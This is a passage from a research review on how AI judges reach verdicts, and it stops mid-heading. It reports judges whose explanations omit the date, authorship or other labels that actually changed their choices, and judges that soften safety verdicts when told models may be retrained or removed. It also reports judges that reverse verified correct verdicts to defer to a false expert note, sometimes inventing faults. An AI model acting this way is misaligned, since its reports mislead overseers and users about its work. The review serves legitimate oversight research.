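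A judge's weights can be distinctive without having much effect on its verdicts. When the researchers replaced each judge's weights with those of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the equation's accuracy fell only from 82.2 to 79.9 per cent. This is partly because the 87 attributes overlap heavily. Depth had the smallest average weight, but the list also includes detail, breadth, elaboration and explanatory depth, and any of these could receive weight that would otherwise go to depth. As in the earlier examples with accuracy and length, a low weight on depth therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores it.

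A judge's own attribute judgments also predicted its verdicts barely better than the majority's did. The equation was 82.2 per cent accurate with weights fitted to the judge's own attribute judgments and 82.0 per cent accurate with weights fitted to the majority's. This is not quite an observer control, because a majority of 19 judges is less noisy than one judge. But it gives an overseer little reason to treat a judge's description of an answer as privileged information about how the judge reached its verdict.

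As Hoffman warned about clinicians, a good fit does not show that the model judge adds up attributes internally. The judge may weigh correctness heavily for a mathematics question and hardly at all for a poem, and the fitted weight would then be an average of the two.

### Naming criteria without setting their weights

A developer who dislikes a judge's priorities can give the judge a rubric. Cao and colleagues tested this on four judges, using the datasets' reference labels as the target. These labels record which answer should win, according to people, other AI models or a benchmark's designers. For each judge and dataset, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted the labels from the judge's attribute judgments. They then turned the six attributes with the largest weights into a rubric for the judge to apply.

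For comparison, the researchers kept the judge's original judgments on the same six attributes and combined them in an equation, with weights fitted to the labels. In this method, which they call reweighting, the equation chose the winner instead of the judge. They tested both methods on pairs they had set aside.

| Judge | No rubric | Six-criterion rubric | Reweighting the same six | Similarity to target weights, before and after the rubric |
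|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 59, then 54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 60, then 74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 51, then 72 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70, then 72 |

The percentages show agreement with the reference labels. The last column compares the weights fitted to the judge's verdicts with those fitted to the labels, and 100 would mean the two sets were exactly proportional.

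The rubric improved every judge's agreement with the labels but did not determine how each judge weighted the criteria. It named six criteria without specifying their weights or which should prevail in a conflict, so each judge still had to settle these itself. Two judges' weights moved much closer to the target, Llama-4-Scout's barely changed, and Qwen3.5-4B's moved further away even though its verdicts improved. A developer who looked only at agreement could easily assume that all four judges had adopted the intended priorities.

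The rubric may also have changed how the judges assessed the attributes. Their original attribute judgments predicted their new verdicts about three percentage points less well. A judge given a rubric that mentions "clarity" might apply a different idea of clarity, but the researchers could not check this because they did not repeat the attribute questions under the rubric. The rubric also contained no numerical weights, so the test can't show whether a judge would follow them.

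### Fitting the weights outside the judge

Reweighting all 87 attributes raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent across all 21 judges. Every judge improved on average. The models and their attribute judgments did not change, so the whole gain came from weighting those judgments differently.

RM-Bench accounts for a large part of the average gain in agreement, which falls from 5.49 to 3.99 percentage points when that dataset is excluded. In the pairs that the researchers took from RM-Bench, a plain answer is always labelled better than a longer, more heavily formatted one. An equation can capture that pattern almost perfectly, and average agreement on these pairs rose from 65 to 94 per cent.

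Reweighting also made some good judges worse. On JudgeBench, where many verdicts depend on which answer is correct, average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and that of the largest model, Kimi-K3, fell from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent. The test set had only 154 pairs, but that drop still means about 20 more errors. A capable judge can find a mistake by working through the problem, but a fixed sum of general impressions may not reflect what it found.

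Reweighting needs fairly few labels. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, it agreed with the reference labels more often than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself, for all four judges compared. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. However, the full version of reweighting needs 174 requests for every pair of answers, and even the six-attribute version needs 12.

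The main advantage for an overseer is that the written weights are the ones that produce the verdict. The overseer can read them and, if they disagree with the weight on verbosity, change it. But the weights don't show how the judge assessed each attribute, so the judge can still rate an answer as accurate because it sounds confident.

Fitted weights also reflect the preferences in the labels. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the labels 79 per cent of the time in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, but 27 per cent in another dataset, PPE Best-of-K. No single set of weights could fit both datasets well, so someone still has to decide which labels represent the right standard.

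### When a rubric leaves the winner open

A rubric that lists criteria without weights may not determine a winner, even if the judge scores every criterion perfectly. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The table shows which criteria each answer meets and two ways to weight them.

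| Criterion | Answer that meets it | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Under the second, B wins by 0.70 to 0.30. The rubric permits both weightings, so it supports neither winner. A judge that picks a winner has added its own premise, such as that brevity matters more than choice. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion if the judge doesn't disclose the premise. The term describes the unsupported verdict and implies nothing about what the model intended.

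They built a test called TradeoffBench to find out how often this happens. It consists of simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, with five pass-or-fail criteria that a program can check. In the main version, judges received only a list of which answer won on each criterion and an explicit rule, without the answers themselves. An answer could win only if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, the judge had to reply that the result was undetermined. The prompt prohibited invented weights, priorities and majority voting.

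Six open-weight models, tested without reasoning, handled every easy case correctly, including 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and 289 exact ties. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, all six sometimes named a winner that the rule did not allow, at rates from 9 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 per cent for GLM-4-9B. The judges were given no answers to read, so these errors did not come from misreading.

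The researchers then swapped the labels A and B and asked again. In 577 cases, a judge picked the same underlying answer both times, and in all 577 it picked the answer that won on more criteria, which was the majority rule the prompt had banned. When each answer won on the same number of criteria, no judge picked the same answer both times.

The perfect pattern holds for only a minority of the unsupported verdicts. The six models named 2,233 winners in the original order, and about a quarter of those choices stayed the same after the swap. In 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A in both orders. Mistral-Small-24B made no stable choices, because it named a winner only when the majority's favourite was labelled A. For these models, position affected whether they broke the rule and sometimes which answer they picked.

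Even the stable choices do not identify a unique decision rule. Three rules each predict all 72 of Qwen3-8B's stable choices: majority voting, always following the fourth criterion on the list, and always following the fifth. The 72 choices came from only nine distinct patterns of wins and losses, too few to separate these rules. Majority voting is the better overall description because no single criterion explains the choices of all the models. Even though TradeoffBench gave the researchers every cue without error, several rules fitted some models equally well. The ambiguity is greater with 87 overlapping attributes and noisy measurements.

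### What reasoning improved

Pan and colleagues then tested three models with reasoning on, using every possible pattern of wins, losses and ties on the five criteria. The models named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments, whereas the same models did so 2,075 times with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they also answered all the easy cases correctly, so they weren't simply calling everything undetermined. In one of the two errors, the model acknowledged that the criteria conflicted four to one but still named the option favored by four.

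Reasoning helped the models follow a rule they were given but could not supply one that the rubric omitted. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers from TradeoffBench and judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 judgments. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt did not say how to resolve conflicts, it named one 176 times, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. It was free to explain its choice or to reply that the result was undetermined.

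In 119 of the 176 cases, the judge's final answer gave no premise that would justify the choice. Some of these answers described how the two responses did on each criterion and then stated a preference, and 52 contained no explanation. Still, whenever GPT-6.1-sol named a winner and one response had won on more criteria, it chose that response. It named a winner in 23 of 24 cases where the score was four to one, but in only 8 of 148 cases where each response had won on one criterion.

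Choosing by majority is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a rubric, and the prompt did not ban it this time. But the rationale would often omit it, which is a problem for an overseer. The researchers changed both the instructions and the output format (the explicit-rule version allowed only a verdict), so the comparison between zero and 176 doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

Reasoning judges still scored answers differently from human raters. MultiPref is a public dataset in which four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In 23 pairs, all four raters agreed on which answer was ahead on each criterion, and each answer was ahead on at least one. Four reasoning judges assessed these pairs under the explicit rule. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. In all of these verdicts, the judge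 applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which, unlike the raters' judgments, showed no conflict between the criteria.

### Declaring the trade-off

Pan and colleagues propose a procedure they call identified-first evaluation. An ordinary program, not the judge, first checks whether every permitted weighting favours the same answer, and names a winner only if they all do. A developer who needs more decisions adds an explicit premise about the trade-off and records it. The developer then separately measures how often the results agree with the people whose preferences the system should reflect.

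The researchers tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset of 30,425 human comparisons with scores on four criteria. The strict rule, under which the winner can't be behind on any criterion, decided 78.0 per cent of them. They then required each criterion to carry between 20 and 40 per cent of the weight. If one answer scores higher on three criteria and lower on the fourth, it now always wins, because those three carry at least 60 per cent of the weight. If one answer scores higher on two criteria, lower on one and the same on the fourth, the comparison stays undecided, because the two criteria in its favour might carry only 40 per cent together and the one against it might also carry 40.

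This premise raised the share of decided comparisons to 80.5 per cent. On the newly decided comparisons, the result contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent under the strict rule. A developer can also adjust the premise to protect a particular value. When the researchers allowed the criterion for trust, ethics and safety to carry up to 55 per cent of the weight, the other three could no longer outweigh it, and 238 comparisons became undecided again.

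The last step is necessary because a verdict can follow from the rule and still be wrong for a particular person. Using MultiPref, the researchers applied the strict rule to each rater's own scores and compared the result with that rater's overall choice. The two conflicted in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8 per cent. Raters may have adjusted their scores to fit their overall choice, which would make the first figure too low. But the second figure suggests that a system that applies one person's priorities to someone else's perceptions, including an AI judge's, may reach verdicts that the person would not.

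### Reversing the criterion

A more direct test of whether a rubric controls a verdict is to reverse the rubric and keep the answers the same. A judge that follows the rubric should change its verdict, and the test doesn't require estimating the judge's weights. Uyar did this in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* (undated), using pairs of two-sentence biographies. Both biographies of a person were true and gave the same occupation, but each included a different fact. One might say that the person worked in the field of happiness, and the other that she worked in management. One version of the rubric gave more weight to one fact, and a second version gave more weight to the other.

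The judges were two older open models, and each test covered 600 pairs. Under the original rubric, Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 78.3 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 72.7 per cent. Among the pairs each model had judged correctly, Qwen also chose correctly under the reversed rubric 74.0 per cent of the time and Llama 42.9 per cent. Random guessing on the second verdict would have scored about 50 per cent. A test with only the original rubric would have made Llama look nearly as good as Qwen at following it.

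The models did much better with a simpler criterion. When the rubric was an answer key and Uyar replaced the official answer with a different one, both models changed their verdicts correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. They could therefore follow a reversed criterion when only one answer matched it. They had difficulty when both answers were acceptable and only the weights separated them, which is the case a weighted rubric is supposed to settle.

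Uyar inspected 50 failures from each model and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to the order of the biographies rather than a consistent preference for one of them. A stricter prompt that stressed the rubric improved Qwen's performance but worsened Llama's. Under that prompt, Llama chose the first biography 99.4 per cent of the time, regardless of the rubric.

Uyar read each verdict from the model's probabilities for the letters A and B, so neither model could reason first. Judges that reason might do much better, as they did on TradeoffBench. The test takes little enough compute to run on any judge with a weighted rubric, and it can expose a judge that agrees with the reference labels for reasons unrelated to the weights it was told to apply.

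## Swapping labels on answers and reading the judge's explanation

In a label-swap study, an AI judge compares the same two answers twice, and the researchers change only a label that should not matter, such as the year each answer was supposedly written. If the judge picks the answer with the newer date both times, the label probably decided the verdict. The researchers then check whether the judge's explanations mention the label. Unlike the shoppers in the stocking study, an AI judge can repeat a comparison with no memory of the first time, so researchers can see which individual verdicts change.

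In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) swapped labels on texts judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. After each pair, they added made-up labels giving each text's source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown) or year (1950 or 2025). GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72 per cent of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42 per cent of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any explanation, and both wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

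### Shifts with and without a mention of the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each condition again used 100 pairs from each dataset. The table shows some contrasting results. The shift is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the first label listed and the other text had the second than when the labels were swapped.

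| Judge and texts | Labels | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

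Claude 3 Haiku's choices of stories depended heavily on the date, but none of its explanations revealed this. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates more often when judging factual answers. It rarely mentioned them when judging stories, though they affected its choices almost as much. Across all the judges and labels, the average shift was 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories, while mentions of the labels fell from 10 to 2 per cent. The researchers suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended.

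A mention doesn't show that a label mattered, either. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its explanations of factual answers, although ethnicity had little effect on its choices overall. The measure counts any explicit reference, so it could include explanations that call the label irrelevant. An overseer who searched for mentions would have worried about ethnicity and missed the effect of dates on stories.

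People also respond to labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared people with 13 AI models as judges of literary style. Both favoured passages labelled as human-written over passages labelled as AI-written, people by 13.7 percentage points and the models by 34.3. The bias was about the same when the labels used neutral wording or described the machine as an "award-winning AI".

### Counting the verdicts that a label changed

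Suppose a judge compares 400 pairs of answers twice, and the researchers swap the labels "expert" and "student" the second time. The judge chooses the same answer both times in 320 pairs. In 60 pairs it chooses whichever answer has the expert label, and in 20 it chooses whichever has the student label.

Verdicts changed in 80 of the 400 pairs, or 20 per cent. But the net shift towards the expert label is only (60 − 20) / 400, or 10 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between the two kinds of change could be due to chance:

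(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20.

If the label made no difference, the 80 changes should split roughly evenly, and a value this large would occur less than 1 time in 100,000.

Suppose the judge's explanations mention the expert label in only 4 of the 60 pairs where its choice followed that label. If chance changes are equally likely in both directions, chance explains about 20 of the 60, and the label caused the other 40 or so. Even if all four mentions are truthful, the explanations reveal only about a tenth of the label's effect.

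*The Judge Who Never Admits* uses the same name for both ways of counting. In their text, Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that change, which would be 20 per cent in this example, but their tables give the net difference, which would be 10 points. The share of verdicts that changed can't be smaller than the net difference, so the dates must have changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts on stories.

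The difference between the net shift and the number of changed verdicts matters most when the net shift is small. For gender labels, the shifts ranged from −6 to +4 points, and the researchers concluded that the judges were effectively insensitive to these labels. But a judge could favour the woman's text in 20 pairs and the man's in another 20, and the net shift would be zero. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report how many verdicts changed, and how many change when the judge sees the same prompt again.

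Small shifts are also uncertain because there were only 100 pairs. If eight verdicts follow a label and two go against it, the shift is 6 points, but chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about one time in nine. GPT-4o preferred factual answers with a human label over those with a machine label by 4 points in the 2025 study and 6 in the 2026 one, but neither figure is good evidence by itself.

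Both studies set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the likeliest next word instead of sampling at random. This reduces variation between runs but doesn't always remove it, and the researchers didn't repeat any prompts to measure the rest. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent identical prompts twice. In their tests, with different settings and questions, GPT-4o changed its verdict on 4.6 per cent of comparisons drawn from sets of user preferences. They subtracted these changes from the number they found after altering a cue. Random changes could not plausibly explain a net shift of 71 points, but when only a small share of verdicts changed, they could account for much of it.

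In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) counted more carefully for AI models that screened job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. They first excluded features that the model often cited in its reasoning about the original applications. They then altered one feature at a time, applied McNemar's test to the decisions, and searched the reasoning about the altered applications for mentions of that feature only where the decision had changed. This restriction matters because an average over all explanations includes many cases in which the feature had no effect to report. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as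 a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

The researchers counted religion as cited even when the model dismissed it as "not a factor", but not when the model merely repeated the application. They wanted features that models rarely cited, so they excluded any that appeared in more than 30 per cent of the relevant reasoning. Models cited many of the features that the researchers proposed, so the list of unmentioned influences cannot show how often models omit influences in general.

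### Whether silence means an explanation is unfaithful

In both studies, Marioriyad and his co-authors prompted the judge to give its choice first and then a brief reason why that text was better. The studies therefore test the rationale a judge gives for a verdict it has already written. They don't show what the judge would have written if it had reasoned first.

The wording of the question also made the judge less likely to mention the date. The prompt asked why the chosen text was better, and a date isn't usually a merit of a story, so a judge could answer sensibly and still leave out what had affected its choice. A short explanation also has little room for more than the main point. To meet Newell and Shanks's criterion of relevance, the researchers would have to ask the judge whether the date had affected its choice and, if so, in which direction.

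A label could also change how the judge perceives the texts, much as length made answers seem more accurate to the rater in the opening case. Some labels may be reasonable evidence. A scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, and the prompt included no instruction to ignore such information. This helps justify the shift, but it is a weaker excuse for not mentioning the label, since a judge with a good reason to prefer a newer answer could easily have given it.

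Comparing the judge's explanations before and after the labels are swapped can expose an omission that a single explanation cannot. The texts are the same in both runs, so if the judge praises the first answer's clarity in one and the second answer's completeness in the other, both answers had those qualities both times. Unless the judge's preference changed by chance, the explanations left out the label that changed it. It would be fair to call them unfaithful about the label, even if they are accurate about the qualities they mention.

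An overseer normally sees only one of the two explanations and would have no reason to suspect that the label influenced the judge. Repeating the comparison with the labels swapped would reveal that influence without relying on the judge's explanation.

### Judges released in 2026

The six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* are several generations old. Lukassen and his co-authors tested five current ones: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. They used a standard set of misleading cues and told the judges to ignore the order, length and source names of the answers. They counted a bias only if they were confident that the judge reacted wrongly to at least 5% of prompts, beyond the changes that repetition alone would produce.

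By this standard, none of the current judges was biased by a famous model's name on the worse answer, or by a false claim that most people preferred that answer. Swapping the answers' positions changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 21 and 37 for two older judges given the same instruction. Some of the best-known biases have nearly disappeared, at least in their obvious forms.

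Other cues still affected the judges' verdicts. When the judges had to pick the clearer of two correct answers to mathematics and science questions, padding or an emotional tone lowered their average accuracy from 94–98 per cent to 77–84 per cent. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also changed verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues caution that some of the citations were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them. The emotional versions may also have been less clear, since some changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none.

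The judges wrote an explanation before each verdict, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations mentioned the cues. The study shows that several cues have lost their influence, but not whether current judges' explanations mention the remaining ones more often.

A different kind of label still has a large effect on some current models. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave seven models requests to approve or deny, along with past cases and their recorded outcomes. When the researchers changed those outcomes, four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, tended to follow them. The effect was 39.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and an instruction reduced but didn't eliminate it. The researchers detected no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models. But past decisions can be relevant to a new one, so following them is less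 clearly a mistake than preferring a story because of an invented date.

### Telling a judge what its scores will do

Judges may also respond to what they are told will happen after their verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three open-weight judges whether each of 1,520 AI answers was safe or unsafe. They kept the answers the same but varied the prompt. In some runs, it said that low-scoring models would be retrained or permanently removed from service. In others, it said that high-scoring models would reach millions of users.

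On two safety datasets, the judges called answers unsafe 2 to 4 percentage points less often on average when the prompt mentioned a consequence. The largest drop was in a set of subtly harmful answers, such as a description of dangerous chemical reactions with no safety advice. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, called 33.1 per cent of these answers unsafe under the plain prompt and 23.3 per cent when told that high scores would lead to wide release. This was surprising, because wider release is a reason for more caution. The researchers suggest that any mention of high stakes makes judges avoid conflict.

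The extra text is another possible cause. The plain prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant, while the others added "important context" about an evaluation. No version added a neutral statement of similar length, so the study can't separate the effect of the consequences from that of adding a notice.

The headline drop of 9.8 points is also the largest of many comparisons. On the corresponding answers in the second safety dataset, the same promise of wide release made DeepSeek-R1-32B 2.4 points stricter. The model ran with some randomness and judged each answer only once under each prompt. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on these datasets moved towards leniency, but this includes those that didn't move. Their detailed results show 46 shifts towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 of exactly zero. A general tendency towards leniency is still likely,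 though weaker than the headline suggests. The comparisons are also not independent, because each set of three shares a baseline.

The researchers also searched 4,560 passages of DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning for words about the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal this bias. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, but finding no matches is still puzzling, because the list included ordinary words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The software may have failed to search the right text. Someone would need to read a sample of the reasoning before relying on this result.

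### Writing down the evidence before choosing

If judges fit their reasons to a verdict they have already chosen, it may help to make them record the evidence first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open-weight judges that compared two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was meant to be better. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older summarising software.

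Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting every note with a passage from the texts. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it cannot change later. Finally, it combines the scores into a verdict. The researchers compared this method with a direct verdict followed by a short explanation, and with a prompt that told the judge to consider the same four criteria before deciding. The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

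| Result | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the summaries a tie when there were no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after learning that the labels were wrong | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary with padding added | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

Judges were more likely to reward padding when they considered the criteria first than when they gave a direct verdict, possibly because a criterion such as completeness gave them another way to justify favoring a longer text. Requiring them to support each note with a quotation seems to have reduced this tendency, since a judge cannot easily quote new information from a passage that only repeats what came before.

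The large improvement in the middle row partly reflects the number of ties, since a judge that rates most pairs equal has few preferences to change. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the result doesn't show how well the method identifies the better summary when there is one. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

It is also unclear how much of the revision the labels caused. With direct verdicts, the judges moved towards the summary that the "true" labels favoured, but hardly moved when the researchers reversed those labels. For two paraphrases by the same model, both sets of labels are equally arbitrary, so a judge that followed labels should have moved both times. The judges may have been quick to change an answer after any correction.

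Even under the evidence-first method, the judge could see the labels while it wrote its notes, so they could have influenced which passages it quoted. Hiding the labels would be safer where possible. Recording evidence first is more useful against cues that nobody can remove without changing the answer, such as length and tone.

### Judges that investigate before deciding

Some judges can gather evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four such judges whether an AI agent had completed its task. Depending on the task, the judges could run code, query a database, inspect files or search the web. The benchmarks supplied the correct verdicts. Each judge assessed the work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the test with a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

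The table pools the results from five sets of tasks. The last column gives the correlation between the number of steps in the judge's investigation and the chance that the false note overturned a correct verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned by the note | Correlation with length of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | +0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | −0.27 |
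| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | +0.23 |

The two Claude judges were more likely to give in to the note when they had investigated longer, while the other two judges were less likely to. The researchers did not control how long the judges worked, so this doesn't show that investigating made the Claude judges worse. Difficult tasks may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt, and a judge that finds evidence against the expert may keep checking before it defers.

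Some of the overturned verdicts would probably have changed even without the note. Taking the majority of three runs makes this less common, but the researchers did not repeat the three runs without a note to see how often the majority changed. They also tested a much weaker note, in which someone admitted to having "only skimmed" the work. Averaged equally across every combination of judge and task set, it overturned 11 per cent of correct verdicts, compared with 31 per cent for the confident expert's note. The gap suggests that most of the confident note's effect was not random variation.

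The judges' explanations ranged from open deference to invented faults. In a database task, one judge confirmed that an agent had correctly transferred all 200 customer records, but failed the work anyway and wrote that it was deferring to the expert. An overseer who read this explanation would know what had gone wrong.

Other explanations were less useful to the overseer. In a research task, the agent named a Wikipedia page in its answer but didn't link to it. The judge accepted this in all three runs without the note, but in all three runs with the note it failed the answer and gave the missing link as a reason. That explanation was accurate, but it didn't explain why the same omission was acceptable without the note. In a third case, a judge confirmed that an agent had sorted every file correctly, then failed the work because a checker might look in a different folder.

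Brown and colleagues had three language models compare the judges' runs with and without the note and classify each failure. In 67 to 75 per cent of the Claude judges' failures, the judge found the right evidence and then reversed its conclusion to match the note, which the researchers call over-trust. The other two judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too early. These shares are approximate because it can be hard to tell whether a judge reinterpreted evidence or invented it.

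An expert's opinion is also more relevant than an invented date, and a judge that ignored it completely would lose useful information. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's original verdict was wrong, a note supporting the opposite verdict led it to correct its mistake 30 per cent of the time. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from a decisive new check that the judge had skipped. In one case, a website had blocked access to a list of films, and the judge first assumed that the agent's claim about the list was true. After reading the note, it found an archived copy showing that the claim was false.

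As another remedy, the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to work out the task's requirements and cite a specific observation for each one before passing the work. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18 to 16 per cent. Tapwal and colleagues had much better results with small judges, but their method prevented the judge from reconsidering its own notes, and their tasks were simpler. The Claude judges usually had the right evidence already, so asking for more of it did not address how they weighed it against the expert's opinion.

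A one-line warning to ignore any earlier verdict worked better, cutting the share to 5 per cent. With the warning, the note also corrected fewer wrong verdicts, 12 per cent instead of 30. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against an influence they had not anticipated.

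## Whether reasoning written before an answer shows what moved it

Unlike a rationale written after the answer, a chain of thought can help produce the answer, as when a model multiplies two numbers in writing and then uses the product. But the text can still leave out what decided the answer. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions that have a correct answer, because errors and contradictions are easier to spot in answers to these than in a verdict about which of two stories is better.

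### Planting a hint

In one kind of test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In an early version, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, as nostalgebraist's essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) describes. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned it.

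In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, metadata attached to the question, details of the grading, and information the model was not supposed to have. According to Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints only 39 per cent of the time, though Young questions what such a figure means. Rates also vary widely between models and tasks. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that, on four sets of mathematics and logic problems, GPT-4o acknowledged hints 5 to 16 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 2 Flash 22 to 56 per cent.

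Asking models directly produces a very different result. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models confirmed 99.4 per cent of the time that they had seen the hint. The question meets Newell and Shanks's criterion of relevance, but it reveals what the researchers are looking for, a problem that Adair and Spinner raised about people and that is known as demand characteristics. A model can also notice a hint without being influenced by it.

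### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Another approach is to interfere with the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a large Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. In a second test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

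One question stated that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of 7.2. The written calculation had influenced the answer.

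The table shows results for four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
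| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

When the researchers removed the whole chain of reasoning, the answer changed more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer most of the science questions without the chain, so the reasoning added little. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers without making them more accurate.

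Two further tests checked for influences that a reader could not see. The first tested whether the model benefited from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the words were. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy. The second tested whether the choice of words carried hidden information, and rewording the reasoning made little difference.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models wrote less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions whether their measure can support this conclusion. A model that can answer a question unaided will usually keep its answer when researchers delete its reasoning, so greater ability can look like lower faithfulness. The test measures how much the model needed the text, but a model could correctly describe its reasons in text it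 did not need.

### Asking a question both ways

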